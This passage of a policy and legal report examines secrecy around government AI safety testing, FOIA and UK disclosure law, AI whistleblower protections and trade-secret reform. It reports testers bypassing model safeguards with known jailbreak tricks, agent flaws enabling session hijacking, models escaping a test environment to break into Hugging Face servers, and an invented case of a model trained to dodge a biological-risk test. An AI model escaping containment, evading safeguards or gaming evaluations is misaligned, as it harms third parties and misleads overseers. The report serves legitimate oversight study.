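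Public access then narrowed. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a framework through which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The access would be subject to "nondisclosure requirements", among other conditions. The order classified the tests of models' hacking abilities and left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models the framework covers.

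About a week later, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results within government. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center was still not publishing its research.

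The White House completed the framework by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. A developer outside the process therefore can't read the confidentiality terms it would accept by joining, and neither can anyone who wants to know what the government may later publish.

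### What the agencies have published about named models

Government testers can publish useful reports without giving away a developer's methods. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly reported on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. The reports named the models, described the types of task and gave scores. They also included unwelcome findings, such as that the American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks.

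A year later, the companies published results from the same kind of work. NIST (2025) announced that CAISI and the British institute had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and referred readers to the companies' blogs for the resulting improvements. OpenAI's post described two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But OpenAI chose what to include, so readers can't tell from the post whether it left out other findings.

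CAISI disclosed much more about a Chinese developer's models. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek reported that one model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI needed no agreement with the company and owed it no confidentiality. CAISI also had a policy reason to publish, since the administration had asked it to assess Chinese models. The published findings later became narrower, however. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that CAISI had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship.

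These reports cover only a small part of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. For the rest, the public usually doesn't know which model it tested, for how long, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. The British institute has sometimes published scores without naming the models. Its first published results, in May 2024, gave scores for five models identified only by colours. Such scores can show how fast abilities are advancing, but a customer can't use them to choose a product.

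### Why American law keeps test records closed

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) entitles anyone to a federal agency's records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and also "commercial or financial information obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential. The second category matters more here because information can fall into it without meeting any of the tests for a trade secret.

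For decades, most courts asked whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, where a South Dakota newspaper had asked how much money each grocery store received through the food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is essential. Information that a developer shares under a testing agreement with a confidentiality clause would normally meet both conditions, so an ordinary project schedule could qualify as well as a description of a training method.

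A 2016 amendment restores part of the old test. It allows an agency to withhold an exempt record only if the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The amendment did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had made its request in 2011, so courts have worked out what it means for Exemption 4 mostly since that case. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about drug-trial records, the federal appeals court in New York held that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. In 2019, a trial judge in California had taken a view more favourable to secrecy, reasoning that disclosure harms the protected interest simply by making private information public.

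The choice between these readings could decide whether a bad test result becomes public. Under the California reading, the agency has to show little more than that the developer kept the result private. Under the New York reading, it must explain how publication would hurt the developer's business. Lost sales might count as harm, but courts applying the old test usually excluded harm from embarrassing publicity and looked for harm from a competitor's use of the information. It is unclear whether that limit survived *Argus Leader*.

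Officials also have a personal reason to be cautious. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses the job. An official who withholds too much runs far less risk. The act doesn't prevent disclosures that FOIA requires, but the federal appeals court in Washington reads it as at least as broad as Exemption 4, so an agency generally can't release exempt business information merely because it thinks the public would benefit.

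Another statute protects information shared or produced under cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory and a company work together. The laboratory may not disclose confidential business information it receives from the company. It may also keep results developed under the agreement confidential for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. That could include scores produced by government testers. NIST's announcements describe memoranda and "agreements" but don't mention the statute, so a requester should ask which legal authority each agreement was made under.

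If the statute doesn't apply, an Exemption 4 claim is weakest for the government's own findings, because the exemption protects information "obtained from a person". In 2010, the appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans, partly because the Fed had generated the information itself rather than obtaining it from the banks. Similarly, CAISI arguably generates a score when it runs a test. A developer would reply that the score reveals something about a model it supplied in confidence, and courts do protect government documents that would reveal a company's information. This argument is stronger for a detailed table of results than for a sentence giving CAISI's conclusion.

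Suppose CAISI repeated Larkfield's biological-weapon trial and wrote a report. A requester would meet different obstacles for different parts of the file:

| Part of the file | Likely ground for refusal | Best argument for release |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's grading program | Exemption 4 | Little, unless Larkfield has published it |
| CAISI's scores and conclusion | Exemption 4, or Exemption 3 if the cooperative-research statute applies | CAISI produced them, and a rival couldn't use the conclusion |
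| Advice to senior officials | Exemption 5, for internal deliberations | Facts are separable from advice |
| The test tasks | Exemption 1, if properly classified | A general description wouldn't help an attacker |
| The testing agreement | Exemption 4 | Rules on publication reveal nothing about the model |

Classification would be the hardest of these obstacles to overcome, and a narrower trade-secret rule would not affect it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres with secure facilities review the assessments. Independent reviewers could then catch mistakes, although the public still wouldn't see the results.

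### How British law differs

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the AI Security Institute through its parent department. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose disclosure would be likely to prejudice commercial interests, but the department must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act does not require this balancing.

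Section 41 is harder to overcome. It exempts information the department obtained from someone else if disclosure would be an actionable breach of confidence. It has no separate balancing test, though the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence. Like Exemption 4, it applies more readily to a developer's documents than to the testers' conclusions. Section 24 protects national security. The department normally has 20 working days to answer. A requester who is refused can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner for free, and then appeal to a tribunal.

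### Requesting a test report in the United States

A request works best if it makes a partial release easy.

1. Find the right agency. NIST handles requests for CAISI's records, but other agencies may hold copies. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move and answer to the heads of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. FOIA covers both offices, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit that is suing for AI records. It doesn't cover White House staff who only advise the president, so send the request to every agency that may hold the record.

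2. Ask for a document, because an agency doesn't have to answer questions or write anything new. For Larkfield, one could request "CAISI's final evaluation report on the model, including the passages that state what CAISI tested, on what dates, with which safeguards removed, and what it concluded." Ask separately for the testing agreement. A demand for "all records about Larkfield" would take months to search and invite a broad refusal.

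3. Ask for everything that can be separated from exempt material, and for a list of whatever the agency withholds. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) is a good model. It asks the agency to describe each withheld record and give the legal and factual grounds, and to explain how exempt material is spread through a document. It also requests the search terms the agency used. Agencies usually owe a detailed index only once a lawsuit begins, but asking early costs nothing.

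4. Request a fee waiver and, if there is real urgency, faster processing. The normal deadline is 20 business days, which an agency can extend in unusual circumstances. An agency must decide within 10 calendar days whether to expedite. The requester has to show a compelling need, such as an urgent need to inform the public about government activity by someone whose main work is spreading information. An ordinary researcher may not qualify.

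5. Expect the company to object. If the agency thinks a record may contain confidential business information, it normally notifies the company and gives it time to explain what should stay secret. Ask the agency to require reasons for each passage, and point out anything the developer has already published. The agency makes the decision, not the company. But if the agency decides to release the record, the company can sue to stop it.

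6. Check a partial release for excessive redactions. If CAISI blacks out Larkfield's conclusion along with the grading program, the requester can argue that the conclusion is separable. The agency should also have explained what harm it foresees from releasing that passage.

7. Appeal within the agency. The requester has at least 90 days and needs no lawyer. The appeal should challenge each exemption separately. For example, it could argue that CAISI generated the score itself and that the agency has identified no harm to Larkfield's business. A federal mediation office can also help with disputes.

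8. Sue in federal court if the appeal fails, or sooner if the agency misses its deadline. The agency has to justify its withholdings to a judge, who can read the records privately and isn't bound by the agency's view. A requester who wins a substantial part of the case may recover legal costs. Even so, a lawsuit can easily outlast the period in which a test result is useful.

### What happened when people asked

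Protect Democracy brought the best-documented case. On August 7, 2026, it asked four agencies for the new framework, the names of the participating companies, the legal authority for the programme, and records on a related clearinghouse for software flaws. It didn't seek the classified benchmarks or any model's test results. According to Protect Democracy's (2026) court declaration, the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days. The group sued on September 1 to enforce its request for faster processing.

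In September, the two sides agreed on a narrower list of records, but on October 30 the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which links to the government's letter, reports that the 30 records total 60 pages and that the agencies considered no part suitable for separate release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

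The government withheld all seven pages of the framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which cover classified information, information that other statutes protect and internal deliberations. It did not cite Exemption 4. The classification claim is surprising, because the executive order doesn't designate the framework as classified. An official told Axios for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that just because things were unclassified didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Parts of the text may describe classified thresholds, but that wouldn't explain withholding every line. It is also hard to see how a finished framework that officials have gone over with companies is still an internal deliberation. A judge could order partial release, but the refusal has already kept the rules secret through three months of model releases.

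In an earlier request, the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom asked NIST for the AI Safety Institute's communications with members of its industry consortium that contained words such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias" (ADF 2025). The group wanted evidence of influence on how AI systems handle speech rather than test results. No court appears to have ruled on a request for a CAISI report about a named model, so the argument that CAISI's scores fall outside Exemption 4 is untested.

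### Would developers stop volunteering?

As with private evaluators, the best argument for secrecy is that developers who fear publication can refuse or limit access. The Congressional Research Service warns that the current framework could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials may also do more good by warning a developer privately about a dangerous flaw than by publishing a report.

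American courts have accepted this reasoning in another field. A nuclear industry group gave safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them without the group's consent. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the appeals court in Washington let the commission withhold the reports. It held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider wouldn't customarily release it to the public, because disclosure could lead providers to stop sharing it. The case shows that a court found this risk plausible, but not how many companies would actually stop sharing information.

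AI developers' behavior so far gives some reason to doubt that modest disclosure would drive them away. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the institute after it published the 2024 reports, including the one on Claude's weak safeguards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, when CAISI was still publishing. OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened a week before news of the pause. The reported order to stop publishing came from administration officials worried about misuse of powerful models, so it isn't evidence that developers had threatened to leave.

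OpenAI also disclosed far more embarrassing information in August 2026. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, within about six weeks OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, which it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. OpenAI may have found silence impractical because the break-in had an outside victim.

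The evidence fits the view that developers will tolerate a rule that discloses a test's date, the access granted and a one-sentence conclusion. It is little help in predicting how they would respond to a rule that exposed attack methods or training details, which would threaten them much more. Developers knew about the 2024 reports in advance, and OpenAI wrote its own account of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so neither case shows what would happen if the public could obtain everything.

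Developers may also have reasons to cooperate that don't depend on secrecy. CAISI offers access to government expertise in fields such as weapons and hacking, where a company may lack the classified knowledge to test its own model. The government also has other powers. In June 2026 a Commerce Department export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. A developer that refuses a voluntary test has to consider how officials might respond. That risk makes a threat to withdraw less credible and the arrangement less voluntary than it looks.

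A legal duty to submit to testing would largely remove the threat. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already demand access to a model even if the developer objects to the confidentiality terms. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the Congressional Research Service lists a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

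Compulsory testing wouldn't by itself make the results public. Before *Argus Leader*, courts in Washington gave stronger protection to information that companies volunteered than to information the government required. The Supreme Court's definition of "confidential" doesn't include that distinction, so a developer could still invoke Exemption 4 for material it was required to supply. Congress would also have to require publication of particular findings, and developers might then bring constitutional claims for compensation.

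Some cooperation would remain voluntary under any law. A statute can require Larkfield to hand over a model without safeguards, but its engineers know which tests are likely to fail and why. If Larkfield expected every conversation with CAISI to become public, its engineers would probably answer only the questions they were asked. This is a good reason to keep informal technical discussions confidential, but a weak reason to withhold the final conclusion.

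## What employees may disclose

Larkfield's engineers know which of its tests were likely to fail, but nearly all of them will have signed contracts that forbid them to tell outsiders. An employee's confidentiality agreement usually covers whatever the company hasn't published, and it continues after the employee leaves. It is broader than trade-secret law because it can cover a safety conclusion on its own, even if no competitor could use it. Some employees have also had to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticize the company.

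If an employee reveals a trade secret, a court can order the employee to stop and award damages. In serious cases, it can add punitive damages and the company's legal fees. Criminal prosecution is less likely for someone who only wants to warn people. The main federal offence carries up to 10 years in prison, but under govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* it applies only if the person intends to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.

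Even a weak lawsuit can frighten an employee into silence. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that whistleblowers face companies with "lawyers who are set up to harm you", according to the San Francisco Public Press.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, to get them to sign non-disparagement agreements. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023, said he signed only to avoid losing his equity (Fortune, 2024). He also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

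The news site Vox exposed the terms that May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that the agreement banned criticism of OpenAI for life. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. But Vox obtained company documents containing such provisions. Altman had reportedly signed some of them, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. According to Gizmodo, some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign. Within days, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

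In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegally restricted its staff. They also asked the commission to review the company's efforts to comply with SEC rules (Reuters 2024). Those rules forbid companies to impede reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, but they don't give employees a general right to discuss AI safety in public. Republican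 Senator Chuck Grassley then asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements (Grassley 2024).

Former employees have since criticised OpenAI more openly. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a court to accept a brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms because of public pressure, not a court ruling, and dropping them did not free anyone to reveal confidential information.

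Current employees can still lose their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that outsiders can almost never prove whether such a firing was retaliation.

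### Where an employee can take a concern

American law protects some reports to officials, lawyers and managers, but none of the American protections described below expressly covers an employee who goes to the press.

| Route | Who can use it | To whom they may speak | About what | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual, including contractors | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | A suspected violation of law | No |
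| California's SB 53 | "Covered employees" of frontier developers | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | A suspected violation of law | No |
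| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Violations of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a serious danger, security gaps | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Under certain conditions |

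The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, gives people immunity from state and federal trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee it failed to notify. The immunity doesn't stop a company from firing someone, although a person who sues over retaliation may use the secret in court under seal. The immunity provision, available on govinfo, also doesn't mention breach-of-contract claims or excuse unlawful access to files.

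California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation and bars developers from using contracts to prevent protected reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to the text on FindLaw.

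SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this could include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that developers feared whistleblowers would expose their trade secrets, and that his group took this concern seriously.

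SB 53 protects employees who warn of a specific and substantial danger before harm occurs, so the Public Press overstates the problem when it presents the law as offering almost no protection at that stage. But the danger must meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk, and few employees could confidently estimate whether it does. New York's existing whistleblower law has no such threshold.

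Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect employees who disclose "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and they couldn't sign away their rights under it. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back and twice the lost pay.

The bill went to a committee, and in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed one version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). If Congress enacts neither the bill nor the amendment before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to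 reintroduce their proposals.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several weaknesses. An employee who reports a danger would also have to show that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it, so a developer could cite almost any response as a defence. The bill doesn't cover violations of state AI laws or protect staff of independent evaluators such as METR. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a danger is serious and imminent.

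The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public after authorities failed to act on an earlier report in time, or who have good reason to believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is also lawful under EU trade-secret law. Member states apply these rules through their own legislation, so an engineer employed in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on them against an American employer.

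### An invented example: the engineer and the false assessment

Suppose Larkfield's next model scores low on the biological-weapon trial. The company's transparency report says the model "lacks the knowledge to help a novice". An engineer on the training team believes this is false. She knows Larkfield used a confidential technique to make the model answer vaguely whenever a question resembled one from the trial. If a user rewords the question, the model answers it well. The technique is valuable to competitors because it suppresses one kind of answer without making the model worse at anything else.

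She has a legal violation to report, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains. Larkfield could answer that the people who wrote the statement were honest and reasonable, so any evidence that they knew about the technique matters as much as the technique itself.

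Her safest first step is to see her own lawyer. The federal immunity lets her describe the technique to the lawyer in confidence for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation, which doesn't have to be a violation of federal law. She shouldn't copy files she has no permission to open.

The lawyer would then have to work out whether she is a covered employee under SB 53. If she is, the law protects a report to the attorney general, with no exception for trade secrets. If she isn't, she must rely on California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which lets her report the false statement but doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. The federal immunity would still protect her from a trade-secret suit over the technique, but Larkfield might be able to fire her for revealing it.

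She can reduce this risk by leaving the technique out of her first report. For example, she could write: "Larkfield's published statement about biological risk is false. The model scored low because of how the company trained it for this test. The training records for March will show this, and the people who wrote the report had seen them." The attorney general could then seek the records from Larkfield.

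Telling a journalist the same thing would be much riskier for her. Her statement that the assessment is false probably isn't a trade secret, but her confidentiality agreement may well cover it, and none of the American routes would protect her. If she uses only those routes, the public may never hear about the problem, because the attorney general doesn't have to publish her report or act on it.

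The federal bill would also let her report to Congress. But the false statement violates a state law, so unless it also violates a federal one, she would have to show that the model was dangerous and that Larkfield had failed to respond appropriately.

### What xAI had to prove against OpenAI

If the engineer took a job with one of Larkfield's competitors instead, she could use much of what she knows. California doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, and trade-secret law generally lets people use their skills and general experience in a new job. She can't lawfully take the technique, but she may remember it well enough to steer her new colleagues away from approaches that Larkfield found useless.

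Larkfield would have to show more than the hiring to win a trade-secret case against the new employer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

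xAI tried again with claims about OpenAI's recruitment of one engineer, Xuechen Li. On June 15, Lin dismissed the case for good. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning.

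A recruiter's message asking for code would have made xAI's case much stronger. Without such evidence, a company has to allege facts about conversations inside a competitor's offices, which it can seldom observe. It is easier to build a case against a departing employee, because the old employer can search its own systems for signs of copying. xAI has separately sued a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI.

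### Do competitors learn more than the public?

As written, the law gives employees more freedom to disclose trade secrets in the public interest than to competitors. An employee may disclose a trade secret to a government official in some circumstances, but may never disclose one to a new employer without the owner's consent. The law also protects files and code well against competitors, since copying often leaves a trace and stealing for a competitor's benefit can be a crime.

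Confidentiality law is much less effective at keeping employees' experience from competitors than at keeping information from the public. An engineer who joins a competitor can use what she remembers without handing over a document, and her old employer may never find out. She will also earn a salary there, which a newspaper wouldn't pay her. If she speaks to a newspaper, the company will read the article and look for the source, and she may lose her job.

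The xAI case ended before trial, so it can't show how much confidential knowledge moves this way. Developers evidently think lawsuits are worth bringing. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe these suits as a powerful tool against both competitors and former employees.

The difference is probably greatest for unwelcome safety conclusions. Competitors could learn informally from a new hire that Larkfield's published assessment is unreliable, and Larkfield would struggle to prove that they had obtained a trade secret. Its customers need that warning more, but the engineer would risk her career by giving it to them.

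## Drafting a narrower secrecy rule

If the law required Larkfield to publish the result of its biological-weapon test, its engineer would not have to risk her career to warn customers. A legislature writing such a law must decide which information loses protection, who sees it, who settles disputes, who has to prove what, and when protection ends. American lawmakers have already made these choices for industrial chemicals and for fracking, which injects water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. The results so far are mixed, and a drafter can learn at least as much from the failures as from the successes.

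### Which information loses protection

A drafter can list kinds of information that nobody may keep secret, or write a general standard and let someone apply it to each case.

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, uses lists to define what companies can keep confidential. Congress rewrote its confidentiality section in 2016. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company can't use a confidentiality claim to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from releasing a health and safety study of a chemical on the market. The EPA still has to remove anything that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Another list covers information that companies can keep confidential without giving detailed reasons, such as sales data and customers' names.

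These lists left room for a dispute over whether a study includes the name of the chemical. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), argues in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency* that it does. Denison found that EPA had let companies hide the name in at least 23 notices of substantial risk. Duvall (2018), making the industry's case, reads the same act as protecting secret chemical identities, even in safety studies. Readers of a notice without the name learn that some substance may be dangerous, but not which one. An AI law could have the same gap if it opened up "safety results" without specifying that a result includes the model's name and version and whether its safeguards were on.

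The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 22-1348* (2022) is more precise. It requires the state's oil and gas regulator to publish an alphabetical list for each well, giving the name and registry number of every chemical used underground but leaving out product names and amounts. The chemical names and numbers can't be trade secrets, but formulas and processes keep their protection. Residents can see what went into the ground without competitors easily learning which ingredients belong to which product.

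A similar list for AI safety reports might look like this:

| Treatment | Information |
|---|---|
| Never a trade secret | Which dangers the developer tested for and when; whether the model crossed the developer's own threshold; whether the safeguards were on; whether an outside evaluator disagreed |
| Always protected from publication | Weights, source code, the exact mixture of training data |
| Decided case by case | Exact scores, the workings of a new test, the technical reason a safeguard failed |

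Lists are easy to apply, but they can't cover facts that nobody foresaw. Hattingh therefore proposes a general standard for AI laws. A developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information whose disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public about the nature and extent of catastrophic risks", or about how the developer manages those risks. It could still redact on other grounds, such as public safety. He would allow lists as a supplement, for example to confirm that model weights stay exempt.

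Hattingh cites two precedents for his standard, a California statute that denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data and a proposed federal law on AI liability. Under the federal bill, a developer that wanted protection from lawsuits could redact only secrets "unrelated to the safety" of its product. Hattingh proposed his standard in September 2025, and none of the three state AI laws includes it.

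The word "necessary" lets a developer keep a secret if it publishes a less revealing sentence that informs the public just as well. What is necessary also depends on what the developer has claimed. Larkfield's finding that removing virology papers did not make its model safer could usually stay secret, because the public can understand the risk without it. But if Larkfield advertised the removal as a safeguard, the public would need to know that it hadn't worked.

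### Who sees it

Some information is too sensitive to publish but still useful to a regulator or a doctor. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA must share confidential information with federal officials who need it to protect health or the environment, and with states that agree to safeguard it. A doctor or nurse treating a patient can obtain it by explaining the need in writing and signing a confidentiality agreement. In an emergency, the doctor can get the information first and do the paperwork later. Anyone who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year, but a doctor may tell the patient.

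Fracking laws have often been weaker on this point. McFeeley (2014) found that few states ensured that medical staff and emergency responders could get all the information they might need. The California Legislature's *SB 4* did better at giving the state's regulator access. It requires suppliers to give the regulator the composition of their additives even when they claim a trade secret.

An AI law could give state officials and vetted researchers the full safety report under a duty of confidence. It could also give faster access to people dealing with an incident, such as staff at a hospital whose computers a model has just broken into. Margoni and King describe the EU's AI Act as directing sensitive information to narrower audiences. Hattingh, writing about a California law on training data, accepts that disclosure to regulators might satisfy part of the public's interest.

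Tiered access does little for the public unless the people with access can say what they concluded. The rule should require reviewers to publish a short finding and forbid the developer from editing it.

Companies may fight even limited disclosure. *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026), a note by the law firm Steptoe, describes a lawsuit in which EDF sought unredacted copies of about 84 notices for new chemicals. A federal court ordered EPA to produce them by March 23, 2026, with restrictions on their use. One of the companies, Arkema, sued to stop the disclosure, partly because it thought the restrictions were too weak. EPA missed the deadline and asked the court to put the order on hold.

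### Who decides

McFeeley found that most fracking states accepted companies' trade-secret claims without any justification or oversight, so in practice the companies decided for themselves what to keep secret. Many states have companies report to FracFocus, an online registry that the oil and gas industry supports. According to *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013), a landowner couldn't use public-records laws to get withheld information from the registry, because those laws didn't apply to it. The landowner also couldn't challenge the trade-secret claim with the state unless the company had reported to the state too.

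Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, found that the share of FracFocus reports withholding at least one ingredient rose from 79.3 percent in 2014 to 87.5 percent in 2022.

Regulators had hoped that a better form would solve the problem. The traditional form lists each product's ingredients separately. A newer one lists all the ingredients together, much as Colorado's law later required, so that competitors can't easily work out a product's recipe. According to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, Harvard researchers found early on that withholding fell by more than 75 percent when companies reported this way. FracFocus made the new form the default in 2016.

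The improvement didn't last. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, compared the share of each type of form that withheld at least one ingredient:

| Period | New form | Traditional form |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2016 | 76% | 93% |
| October to December 2018 | 88% | 85% |

The companies that chose the new form while it was optional may have been more willing to disclose. Once it became the default, other companies used it and kept making the same secrecy claims. The form had weakened the argument for secrecy, but nobody required companies to justify their claims. AI developers could likewise adopt a better template for safety reports and continue to claim secrecy as before.

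TSCA puts EPA in charge. Within 90 days, the agency must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that companies have to justify. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results up to April 2025 ("CBI" stands for confidential business information):

| Final decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
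| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |

EPA rejected at least part of what companies wanted to hide in about four cases out of ten. This is good evidence that companies claim too much when they expect little scrutiny, though it doesn't show how often AI developers would do the same. EPA was far more lenient at first. It took three and a half years to publish its first 667 decisions, and Denison calculates that it approved the companies' claims in whole or in part in 97.8 percent of them. EPA has since changed how it counts cases, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

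The size of EPA's backlog is unclear. EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review in April 2025, but subtracting the cases it had finished from its total of 25,027 leaves about 7,500, which is close to the 7,121 it reported for October 2024.

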